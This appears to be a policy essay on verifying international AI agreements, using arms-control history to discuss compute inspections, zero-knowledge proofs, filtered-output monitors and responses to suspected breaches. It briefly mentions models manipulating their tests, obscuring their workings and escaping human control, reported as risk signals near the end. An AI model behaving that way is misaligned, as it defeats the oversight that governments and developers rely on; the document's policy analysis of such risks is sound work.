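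The 1987 treaty allowed a narrower kind of inspection. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they considered the chance of detection high enough.

In Iraq, inspections did help spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched for Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States was meanwhile trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

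Inspectors had good reasons to visit the places where inspections worried Saddam most. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also protected him personally. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at sites connected with his security. Senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended.

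Coe and Vaynman go further than the evidence when they conclude that, without this conflict between transparency and security, inspectors could have reassured the United States and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their account of Saddam's fears relies heavily on one scholar, Gregory Koblentz. Iraq may also have doubted that the United States would ever let the sanctions end, however well it cooperated, in which case better protection for Saddam's secrets would not have been enough.

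In December 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. This made the inspectors less dependent on national governments, but some could still have worked for an intelligence service. Coe and Vaynman see the same limit in any neutral monitor that promises to report only whether a state has complied. Such a monitor can in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security, but each side has to believe that it is impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it.

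Rivals have usually inspected each other rather than relying on outsiders. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties to bilateral agreements carried out the inspections themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The conflict between transparency and security therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but it did not necessarily cause every failure to limit them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that a different problem comes first, because both sides have to be willing in principle to make a deal before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it.

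### How earlier inspectors looked without seeing everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during short-notice inspections through *managed access*, rules that let the host shield anything unrelated to compliance. The host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, so the inspectors don't learn what else the samples contain. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host blocks a view, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

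Suppose a company covers a reactor because its shape is a trade secret. The company could still offer inspectors a sample from the outlet pipe. If the sample contains no listed chemical, the inspectors have some evidence of compliance while learning very little about the reactor.

Managed access would protect a data centre's secrets less well. A wall can hide a reactor but not the contents of a log, and no simple test shows whether a piece of code is on a forbidden list. Access would also come too late. Under the convention, the host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site, but the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. A chemical plant may retain traces of what it made, while a data centre can erase its files, so inspectors would need records of the traffic from before they arrived.

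Even the chemical rules have been tested little under pressure. No member requested a short-notice "challenge" inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that managed access satisfies suspicious governments comes mostly from routine visits and practice exercises.

#### Warheads behind a barrier

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect, because the measurements that prove a warhead is genuine can also reveal its design. One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures something secret but shows the inspector only the answer to an agreed question. For example, it might record the radiation from a closed container and light a green lamp if the plutonium inside exceeds an agreed mass.

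American national laboratories developed *template verification*, in which a device compares an object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) sets three goals for such a test: exposing deliberate fakes, confirming real warheads and collecting no secrets. Radiation spectra help with the first two because they contain so much information, but this also makes it hard to prove that they contain no secrets.

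An information barrier keeps the spectrum inside the device, so both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it transmits more than a green light, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser of Princeton University and two colleagues proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads a count into each detector. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one position and 650 at another, the host loads 700 and 350, so both detectors finish at 1,000. A genuine warhead gives the same total everywhere, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake gives uneven totals.

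A dishonest host could adjust the preloaded counts to suit a fake, so the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the suspect object and which on the accepted warhead. A host that has adjusted one set has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, but only about a 3% chance of escaping it in all five rounds. There is also interest outside the West, where the China Institute of Atomic Energy has since studied a related method that uses deep learning.

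Methods for proving compliance without revealing secrets need a precise question, such as whether two objects match. Inspectors could check whether a computer holds exactly the code that both sides approved, but there is no accepted template against which to compare a model to determine whether it is dangerous.

#### The biological weapons protocol

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, saying the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. The worked example shows how both complaints could be true at once. If disclosure harms a host enough, the host may stop benefiting from inspections before they are intrusive enough to deter cheating.

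Secrecy was only part of the problem, since Daley also mentions disputes over export controls and research on defences against biological weapons. But secrets were especially hard to protect in biology. A chemical inspector can test for a listed nerve agent, whereas finding a dangerous microbe proves little, because vaccine makers and defence laboratories grow the same ones. To find out why a laboratory has the microbe, an inspector may have to read its research records, which contain the company's or the army's secrets.

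Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about the record. Almost every state agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States also allowed inspectors to work physically close to secrets. Baker therefore thinks AI companies and governments could accept inspections too, if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing data. He suggests starting with a limited system, since inspections of intermediate-range missiles came before those of long-range ones.

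The comparison works for the location of a data centre, which satellites can often find anyway. It works less well for the records inside, because a competitor would learn a lot about how to build the model from a complete record of a training run, whereas the address of a missile base doesn't reveal how to build a missile.

### Separating the signal from the secret

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because verifying compliance for such a widely used technology would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technologies supports a similar conclusion. A narrower agreement might have a better chance, but only if inspectors could verify compliance without learning what else the chips are used for.

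Daley makes this a condition of the design and calls it *filterability*. The evidence of compliance has to be separable from the secret, both by technical means and by the rules of the inspecting body. The host also has to be able to verify what that body collected, kept and passed on, because a promise that inspectors will ignore what they happen to see is not enough.

By contrast, under Scher and colleagues' draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the technical body could not filter or withhold anything from the American and Chinese governments. Its staff would have confidentiality duties, with criminal penalties for leaks. This might stop an employee from selling a company's secrets, but the rival government would still receive them lawfully.

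Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. His essay does not describe the tasks or the results. He says the work demonstrates a method but does not show that a whole agreement would be filterable against a hostile state. He calls it conjecture that anyone could achieve this for the largest AI clusters.

One simple way to measure leakage is to count the bits of information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If everyone expects "yes" 99% of the time, the answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. A daily figure for chip use, rounded to the nearest percentage point, could carry almost seven bits, and the total grows every day.

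Inspectors can uncover a secret by asking many related questions, even if each answer reveals little. Suppose a host agrees to say whether a training run used less compute than any threshold the inspectors name. If the inspectors know that the total lies between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they can choose thresholds so that each answer halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. Ten answers are enough to find the total to within half a per cent. An agreement would therefore have to fix the question in advance, or at least limit how many related questions inspectors may ask.

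#### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers have a precise version of what Daley wants, called a *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the required properties. An honest prover should nearly always succeed, a dishonest one should have only a small chance of succeeding, and the checker should learn nothing about the hidden data beyond what the statement reveals.

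For an AI agreement, the host would first publish hashes of its code, data and saved models. It would then prove that files matching those hashes exist and that training with them took less than 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it would also be useful to prove that a developer ran a particular safety test or kept a prohibited dataset out of training. Inspectors would learn whether each claim was true without seeing the files.

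Published designs still reveal things that a government might want to hide. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a design in which a developer commits to a model's weights and to the values the network computes while answering a question. The checker then tests a selection of them. The weights stay hidden, but the model's architecture must be public, including the number of layers and the connections between them. That suits models whose architecture is already published, but leading companies often treat theirs as a trade secret. The proof also covers only running a finished model, not training it.

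*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system for commercial AI services and lists the information it leaks. A customer can see how many tokens the model used for hidden reasoning, the timing of the answer and when the company updates the model. The system hides the total number of requests, which requests the company processed together and which machine handled each one. A counterintelligence officer can use this list to object to specific items. For example, a rival could use the dates of model updates to track a laboratory's progress, even though they reveal nothing about the weights.

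Computing such proofs for very large models also takes a lot of computing power. Cankaya proposes that auditors repeat samples of the work for now and switch to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable". Even with better cryptography, a proof would cover only the files that the host supplies. It couldn't show that the host has no other chips, which the host could use for a forbidden training run in another building. Cankaya and colleagues likewise place the search for undeclared chips outside the scope of their network taps.

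#### Filtered outputs

Another method would check how the host uses a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a program that would read every request and answer inside the host's data centre and report only those that seem to break the rules. Companies already use similar programs to moderate content, and the researchers estimate that a version for treaties would take one or two years to develop. The inspecting state would want to hide how the program works so the host couldn't learn to evade it.

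The program could miss most violations and still be useful. If it recognises only 5% of forbidden requests, and each detection is independent of the others, a project that makes 100 such requests has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. A ban on any discussion of cybersecurity would be easier to enforce than a ban on offensive operations, because the program wouldn't have to determine the user's purpose, but it would also stop a hospital from using the model to protect its network.

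False alarms threaten secrecy more than missed violations do, because someone has to check each flagged request. At a site that handles ten million innocent requests a day, a program that wrongly flags one in a thousand would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. The program reduces how much inspectors have to read, but the requests it flags may be the most sensitive ones. Foreign inspectors who read them might see an intelligence agency's questions, but if only the host reads them, it can explain away a real violation. The researchers warn that governments may struggle to find a way to check flagged requests while protecting sensitive information.

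#### Limits on stored data

An agreement could also limit how long inspectors keep their records, so that a rival can't study them again years later with better tools. But a deletion rule works only if both sides obey it, and nobody can prove that no copy remains. It is safer not to hand the data over, as in the network tap described earlier, where the host stores the traffic and the inspectors receive only hashes.

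Even a hash can reveal information. An inspector who obtains a suspected file from a spy can compute its hash and look for a match among the host's hashes. The host can prevent this by mixing random data into the file before hashing it, but it would then have to keep the random data as well as the file to answer a later challenge.

Early deletion can also destroy evidence. In the earlier example, a training run hidden in the unconfirmed 5% of a log could last two months. A rule that erased everything after thirty days would remove the first half of the evidence before the run crossed the limit. The parties might leave the full data with the host for a year and delete the inspectors' working copies after each check. This protects secrets better than a shared archive, but the host could still claim that an accident had destroyed the records.

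### Better analysis also makes better spying

AI tools could find patterns in satellite images and usage records that human analysts would miss, so optimists expect future monitors to need less access. Harack and colleagues think compliance with rules on data centres could eventually be verified without exposing any party's secrets, and point out that cryptography already supports verification across the internet. But this cryptography mostly protects two willing parties from outsiders, and a treaty has to work even if the owner of the machines is cheating.

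Daley accepts that better tools allow closer monitoring with less intrusion, but adds that they also extract more secrets from the same data. A host that fears this will hand over less data. The other side then becomes less certain that the host is complying and asks for more access, which increases the host's fear. He argues that better tools can therefore make it harder for governments to reach an agreement.

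The worked example suggests when that would happen. At the less sensitive site, with the minimum transparency needed for deterrence, the host lost about 3.2 of the 10 it gained from the agreement. Suppose new tools double the chance of detection for any given amount of access. The parties then need half as much access, which would reduce the host's loss to 0.8 if each level of access were as harmful as before. The host is worse off than before only if the tools also make each level of access more than four times as harmful, and the agreement collapses only if they make it more than about 12 times as harmful. With these numbers, moderate progress in analysis helps. But nobody knows the real numbers, and a government that assumes the worst about future tools might expect far greater harm.

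Filterability can weaken the cycle because a tool can't extract a secret from data it never receives. But rules for inspectors don't bind an intelligence service that combines the inspectors' findings with its other sources. Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable. Tests would have to examine what an adversary could learn from all its sources together, since a report that is harmless on its own might supply the one fact the adversary was missing.

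### What legislatures and citizens can know

A country often discloses more to its treaty partners than to its own public. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed data on individual missiles and bombers, while the public saw mostly totals. A treaty partner needs evidence that the other side is complying. Citizens also want to know whether their own government is keeping its word, whether the inspectors are competent and what the agreement costs them.

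Governments can show legislators classified information that they withhold from the public. Before the Senate voted on New START in 2010, senators could read a classified intelligence estimate of how well the United States would be able to monitor the treaty. The State Department also reports each year on compliance with arms control agreements, in classified and unclassified versions. For an AI agreement, officials could tell a committee in a closed briefing which sites worry the intelligence agencies and how small a cluster they can detect. Members could question the officials but could not share the answers with voters, who would have to trust the members' judgement.

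Without revealing its methods, a government could publish the text of the limits, the number of declared sites and inspections, how many anomalies inspectors had explained or left unresolved, and the kinds of data that foreign inspectors may see. A patient whose hospital uses a monitored data centre has a reasonable claim to know whether an inspector could read medical records, and the government could answer without publishing the design of a sensor.

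Error rates are harder to disclose, because if officials announce that they can't reliably detect clusters below 1,000 chips, they inform potential cheats as well as voters. The panel of trusted experts that Daley proposes could offer a compromise by saying, for example, that the system would probably detect a forbidden run before it finished, without naming the sensor. This would reveal less new information than officials might fear, because outside researchers already publish estimates of what satellites can find.

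Secrecy is hardest to defend when a government accuses another of cheating. Releasing the evidence could persuade the public, but Coe and Vaynman describe a "disclosure dilemma" in which releasing it may make other states less willing to comply or make future cheating harder for the accuser to detect. Officials can also cite these risks to hide an embarrassing error. A legislature could limit that abuse by giving a few members or an independent inspector access to the original evidence, and by requiring officials to release it after a fixed period unless they can show which source its release would still endanger.

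Openness would disadvantage the United States more than China. A free press and public company reports already reveal much about American AI, and American officials in the Cold War believed that such openness gave the Soviet Union an advantage. Anything Congress publishes about monitoring will also reach Beijing, while Chinese citizens have fewer ways to force a comparable disclosure. But a country where much is already public also gives away less by admitting inspectors, because they have less to discover.

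## Deciding how much verification is enough and judging a suspected breach

No monitoring system catches everything, so a government that signs an arms agreement accepts some risk of missing a violation. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the two sides bargained over that risk by negotiating the number of on-site inspections per year. The Soviet Union offered three, and by early 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

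### Three inspections or seven

Scientists from both sides largely agreed at first. Meeting in Geneva in 1958, they concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide that a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection. When formal talks opened that October, the negotiators disagreed widely about how the system would work, according to the US National Academies.

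The original American quota for inspections was based partly on seismology. In the early 1960s, US officials worked with 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20% of the tremors on Soviet territory that instruments couldn't identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Officials later treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter cheating, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In public, the American demand fell from 10–12 to 10 and then to seven within a few weeks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, a report from March 1963. That drop was too fast to have come from advances in seismology.

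The table shows what the numbers would have meant if inspectors had chosen at random among 100 unidentified tremors.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one site if there were ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds were probably better. But even with exact odds, Kennedy would still have had to judge whether a 27% chance of exposure would deter the Soviet leadership, and how much a single secret test would matter. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have accepted the same table and still disagreed. McNamara thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one, while the Chiefs wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

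The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, instead saw the number of inspections as a limit on what foreigners could learn. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by not banning underground tests.

### Technical doubts and political choices

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) traces these arguments from 1945 onwards. She finds that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the agreement and think that workable checks won't cost too much. She argues that efforts fail because rivals who check on each other as adversaries increase the pressure to cheat or spy, and because people who don't want an agreement deliberately make the design problems worse. Her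 history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if inspectors could verify it satisfactorily.

Daley gives an example from her work: a state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on the geology and on whether anyone would notice the digging. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard the plan would be to carry out. Daley expects the same argument over AI. An opponent could describe a forbidden training run scattered across a hundred small sites. Engineers could estimate how much longer the run would take and how many people would know about it, but politicians would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

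Some objections that verification is inadequate expose real defects, so they shouldn't all be treated as pretexts. One way to tell the difference is to ask the objector what chance of detecting a violation would be enough. Someone who can't name a figure probably objects to the agreement itself.

Supporters of arms control, among others inside the US government, have lost technical arguments for political reasons, and a case from 1987 comes close to showing how this happens. The 1974 treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons was still unratified, and six American agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that they split three to three. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA saw no probable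 violation, while the Joint Chiefs, the defence secretary's office and the arms control agency saw one.

They disagreed about how the rock at the test sites affected seismic readings. Seismic waves travelled more strongly from the Soviet site than from the American one in Nevada, so the same explosion looked bigger at the Soviet site, and analysts had to correct for the difference. By a common rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in explosive power raises the seismic magnitude by about 0.75, so an analyst who left out a magnitude correction of 0.2 would read a 150-kiloton Soviet explosion as about 280 kilotons.

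President Reagan broke the tie and accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. The dispute ended only after American scientists measured an explosion directly at the Soviet site in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes that politics shaped the 1987 decision, because an accusation eased the pressure to join Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete ban. He was on the losing side, so his account of the motive needs some caution. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) also conclude in *The politics of verification* that people misused technical arguments in these negotiations.

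### The American standard

The United States has usually asked whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), this means confidence that the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, used similar wording in hearings on the 1987 missile treaty. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

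How much undetected cheating a government can tolerate depends on how low the treaty sets its limit. In *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (2011), Christopher Ford, who was a senior verification official at the State Department, points out that if two states have 30,000 warheads each, a good many hidden weapons might not upset the balance, but a handful could under a total ban. A former Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2021), likewise wants a stricter verification standard for any treaty that adds China and covers small, mobile weapons.

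For an AI agreement, the standard leads to four questions:

- **What is the smallest violation that matters?** If it is a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors have to find something like 10,000 chips working for a month. If it is 10²³, the same chips need only seven hours. Daley adds that the parties must decide how to count a run split among several companies, and when better training methods have made the number obsolete.
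- **What chance of detection is enough?** A government that only wants to make cheating unattractive can accept much lower odds than one that believes a single success would be disastrous.
- **How many false alarms can the parties tolerate?** Each one costs the accused state some secrets and the accuser some credibility.
- **How early must the warning come?** Suppose monitors have a 20% chance each week of noticing a forbidden four-week run. Their chance over the whole run is 59%. If officials need two weeks to confirm the evidence and act, only the first two weeks count, and the chance of a useful warning falls to 36%.

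Baker's addition would suit AI well. A data centre that can't account for 1% of its work in one month has probably had a fault, but one with a similar gap every month deserves a closer look, even if no single gap is large enough for a significant training run.

The word "offset" is harder to apply to AI. A state can offset a rival's extra missiles by building its own or improving its defences, and it might respond similarly if the danger is a rival using AI to gain an advantage in cyberattack. But if the danger is a model that escapes human control, building a second one would not offset it. A government that fears this needs earlier warning so that it can stop the violation.

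### Choosing which sites to inspect

Suppose the parties have declared 200 data centres, and two of them are in breach. Inspectors choose 20 at random and never miss a breach at a site they visit. The probability that they miss both is

(180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 0.81,

so they find at least one with a probability of 19%. To reach 90%, they would have to inspect 137 sites. Four rounds of 20, chosen afresh each time, would raise the chance to 57%, but only if the breaches continued throughout.

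Intelligence can help a lot by narrowing the choice of sites to inspect. Suppose a tip gives inspectors a list of 40 sites. In the table, this list is assumed to contain either both of the sites with breaches or neither. The table also shows what happens if inspectors miss half of the breaches at the sites they visit.

| How inspectors choose 20 sites | Every inspection is reliable | Each inspection misses a breach half the time |
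|---|---|---|
| At random from all 200 | 19% | 10% |
| From a list of 40 that certainly contains both | 76% | 44% |
| From a list of 40 that has a 70% chance of containing both | 53% | 31% |

Even a doubtful tip nearly triples the odds. More visits can't fully make up for unreliable inspections. If each visit misses half of all breaches, visiting all 200 sites once still gives only a 75% chance of finding anything. Inspectors should also keep some visits random, because a host who learned how they chose sites could move the work to one that wasn't on their list. These figures don't cover undeclared data centres.

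False alarms make a reported breach less credible. Suppose inspectors wrongly report a breach at 2% of innocent sites. If they visit all 200 sites and catch both violators, they can also expect about four false reports, so about two in three accusations would be wrong. The expected proportion is the same for smaller random samples. If inspectors instead visit only the sites on the list that certainly contains both violators, about 28% of the reports would be false. A good tip therefore makes inspectors more likely to find a breach and makes their finding more credible, but they still have to confirm the tip with their own evidence.

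### From suspicion to finding

*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) separates three questions about a suspected breach: whether monitors can detect it, who decides whether it is illegal, and how to respond. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control negotiator, thinks the last is probably the weakest part of existing agreements.

Most suspicions begin with something minor. Hafemeister reviews the six violations the US government recorded under the 1987 missile treaty. In one, inspectors found two missiles at a base that should no longer have had them. In another, Soviet officials refused for ten days in March 1990 to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory, until the two sides changed the procedure. Hafemeister calls the violations mostly sloppiness and weighs them against the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union destroyed.

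In another case, East Germany announced in 1990 that it was eliminating some Soviet-made missiles of a type covered by the treaty. American officials hadn't known they were there. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 such missiles to three allies before the treaty took effect. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably violated" the rules on elimination. But American negotiators had not asked about weapons held by allies, partly because they didn't want to discuss missiles that West Germany owned. An AI treaty could have the same gap if it did not cover chips or models that a party had given to an ally before signing.

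Suppose auditors of the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples can't reproduce 4% of the month's declared work. They ask for clarification, and the host has a day to produce the maintenance records and the original data. If these explain the gap, the case ends. If they don't, the other party requests a short-notice challenge inspection. Inspectors preserve the logs, question the staff and repeat more of the computation. They then report whether the gap was a fault, a technical breach such as a late declaration, or a material breach, the term in treaty law for a violation that affects an agreement's basic purpose.

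Challenge inspections could fail if governments are reluctant to request them or if the host refuses. Governments have rarely used them, partly because a request looks like an accusation. Ifft wants them to become an accepted way of clearing up ambiguities, which would be easier if each side had to request a few every year, whether or not it suspected a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could presume that a state that won't cooperate has something to hide, as parties do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make refusal itself a breach.

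Speed is the larger difficulty because the cluster could pass the limit in MIRI's draft before inspectors got inside. An AI agreement would therefore need to stop the suspect computation during the inquiry.

### Accusing a state without exposing the source

A government that learns of a breach from a spy or an intercepted message has to choose between persuading others and protecting the source. The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced this problem several times. In February 1993 the United States let the agency show its governing board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency's own samples had already suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, so the photographs supported evidence that the inspectors themselves could explain. The board asked for access to the sites, North Korea refused, and in April the board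 reported it to the UN Security Council.

The case of Iran was harder. From 2005 the agency received documents that seemed to describe work on a warhead. In 2008 it told its members that it had much of the material only in electronic form and wasn't allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries, and outsiders had no good way to judge whether they were. A state can't properly answer evidence it hasn't seen, but an innocent state and a guilty one would both make that complaint, so it doesn't show which the state is.

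Telling the suspect too much can make verification harder. In 2007 American diplomats gave North Korean officials details of the aluminium tubes their country was thought to have bought for enriching uranium. Ford worried that the diplomats could then declare success if North Korea merely handed over a matching quantity of tubes. North Korea's purchases had also become harder to follow, perhaps because leaks had revealed that American analysts were tracking them.

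The Krasnoyarsk radar was an easier case because it was so large. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed one under construction deep inside Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, and in 1987 they let members of Congress visit. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted it broke the treaty.

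Washington could make this accusation without revealing much about its satellites, because the breach was the building's location and the direction it faced. Once other people knew where it was, they could check. The same would be true of an undeclared data centre, but not of a forbidden training run inside a declared one, because the run would look the same as permitted work from outside.

The six years from discovery to admission also did little harm. Hafemeister considers the radar a clear violation with no military significance, since it could not have helped to shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* accepted the same satellite evidence but took the opposite view of the radar's significance at the time, listing missile-tracking radar among the most serious Soviet violations.

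For AI, the most promising approach is to use secret intelligence to direct an inspection and to base the accusation on what the inspectors find. An intelligence agency might tell the inspectors only that a particular site deserves a visit. Random visits to other sites would make it harder for the host to tell whether there had been a tip. The approach fails if the host refuses entry or has erased the evidence, because the accuser must then ask others to trust its secret intelligence.

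### Wrong intelligence and unwelcome intelligence

Since 2003, it has been much harder for governments to ask others to trust their intelligence. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented much of the case to the Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

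The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from the defector known as Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him, and American agencies relied largely on the German reports. Experts at the US Energy Department doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but other agencies overruled them. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis. But politicians then made the intelligence sound more certain than it was. A Senate committee reported in 2008 that officials' public statements had often left out the analysts' doubts and disagreements.

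Repeated reports can mislead analysts when they come from the same source. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a site is illegal. A defector then reports a violation, and such a report is ten times more likely if the violation is real than if it isn't. The probability rises to about 34%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 84%. But if the second report comes from the same defector by another route, the probability should stay at 34%. An analyst who doesn't know where each report began can easily count the same evidence twice, and the secrecy that protects sources makes this mistake more likely.

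Independent inspectors caught one error before the Iraq war. In February 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents that described Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger. By 7 March the agency had told the Security Council that they were forgeries. This is a strong argument for giving such a body the original evidence, but the finding didn't prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later. Inspectors also couldn't have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Ifft recalls that, even with unlimited access, it took a long time to convince people that there were no Scud missiles there.

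Governments can also prefer not to know about a breach. During the 1990s, the Clinton administration received repeated reports that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan. American law would have required sanctions if it confirmed the transfers, and for several years the State Department maintained that the evidence was insufficient. The administration eventually acknowledged the transfers and waived the sanctions. Clinton said in 1998 that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge" the facts, as Ford recounts.

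If the consequences of a breach are both automatic and severe, officials who don't want a crisis have a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. This complicates the common argument, made by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that detection is not enough without clear and assured consequences. Mild early steps, such as an extra inspection, would make it easier to admit that something is wrong.

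### Who decides

Each government will ultimately reach its own verdict, but a shared process can make those verdicts harder to distort. The agencies that disagreed in 1987 all worked for one president, and a joint American and Chinese body would disagree more often. Under MIRI's draft, both governments have a veto on the ruling council, so either could block a decision against itself. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse, but in an agreement with only two members this would also protect a guilty party.

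Referring the case to the United Nations wouldn't help much. The nuclear agency's board can find a state in breach by a vote, but the case then goes to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

A better arrangement would separate the evidence from the response. A technical panel would report what the records show, how confident it is and where its members disagree, and neither government could stop the report from reaching the parties. Each government would then choose from a list of responses agreed in advance, and could use the mildest without anyone's consent. To settle a case like Krasnoyarsk, where the facts were clear but their importance was disputed, the parties would also need to have defined a significant breach beforehand. Gallagher recommends more joint decision-making for the related reason that verification should reassure states as well as deter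 them.

### Responding before and after the model exists

Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. Scher and colleagues add sanctions and visa bans, with action to disrupt a dangerous AI project as a last resort. Most of these take weeks or months to have an effect, but acting is most useful before the training run ends.

A temporary pause would be quick and fairly cheap. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for three days costs $1.44 million. If the government that requested the pause had to repay this whenever the inquiry found no breach, it would have less reason to use requests to harass its rival. The repayment wouldn't cover the losses from a missed product launch, and the operators of a military data centre might refuse to stop regardless of compensation.

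The options for correcting a breach get worse once the training run is over. The Soviet Union could destroy its missiles in front of inspectors and dismantle its radar, but a finished model is a file, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. A one-terabyte file takes a little over 13 minutes to copy over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second.

The injured state could still restrict what the violator does with the model. Serving millions of users or running thousands of copies to do research requires a lot of chips, which inspectors can count and seal if they still have access. Running a few copies to look for flaws in a rival's power grid requires far fewer chips. The injured state could also declare itself free of the limit and train its own model. That restores the balance between rivals, but it ends the agreement and makes things worse if the models themselves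 are the danger.

Sabotage or a military strike might delay a project in a small state. Using either against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, possibly on evidence as poor as Curveball's. Neither government could credibly promise to attack the other over an ambiguous log.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Because a response after the fact is so weak, Shlomit Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on when to slow AI development. She headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against financial crime. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries need to agree on a list of warning signs, but not on values or a permanent speed limit. Her signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of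 AI research, increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual growth in computing power, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what a system is doing. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

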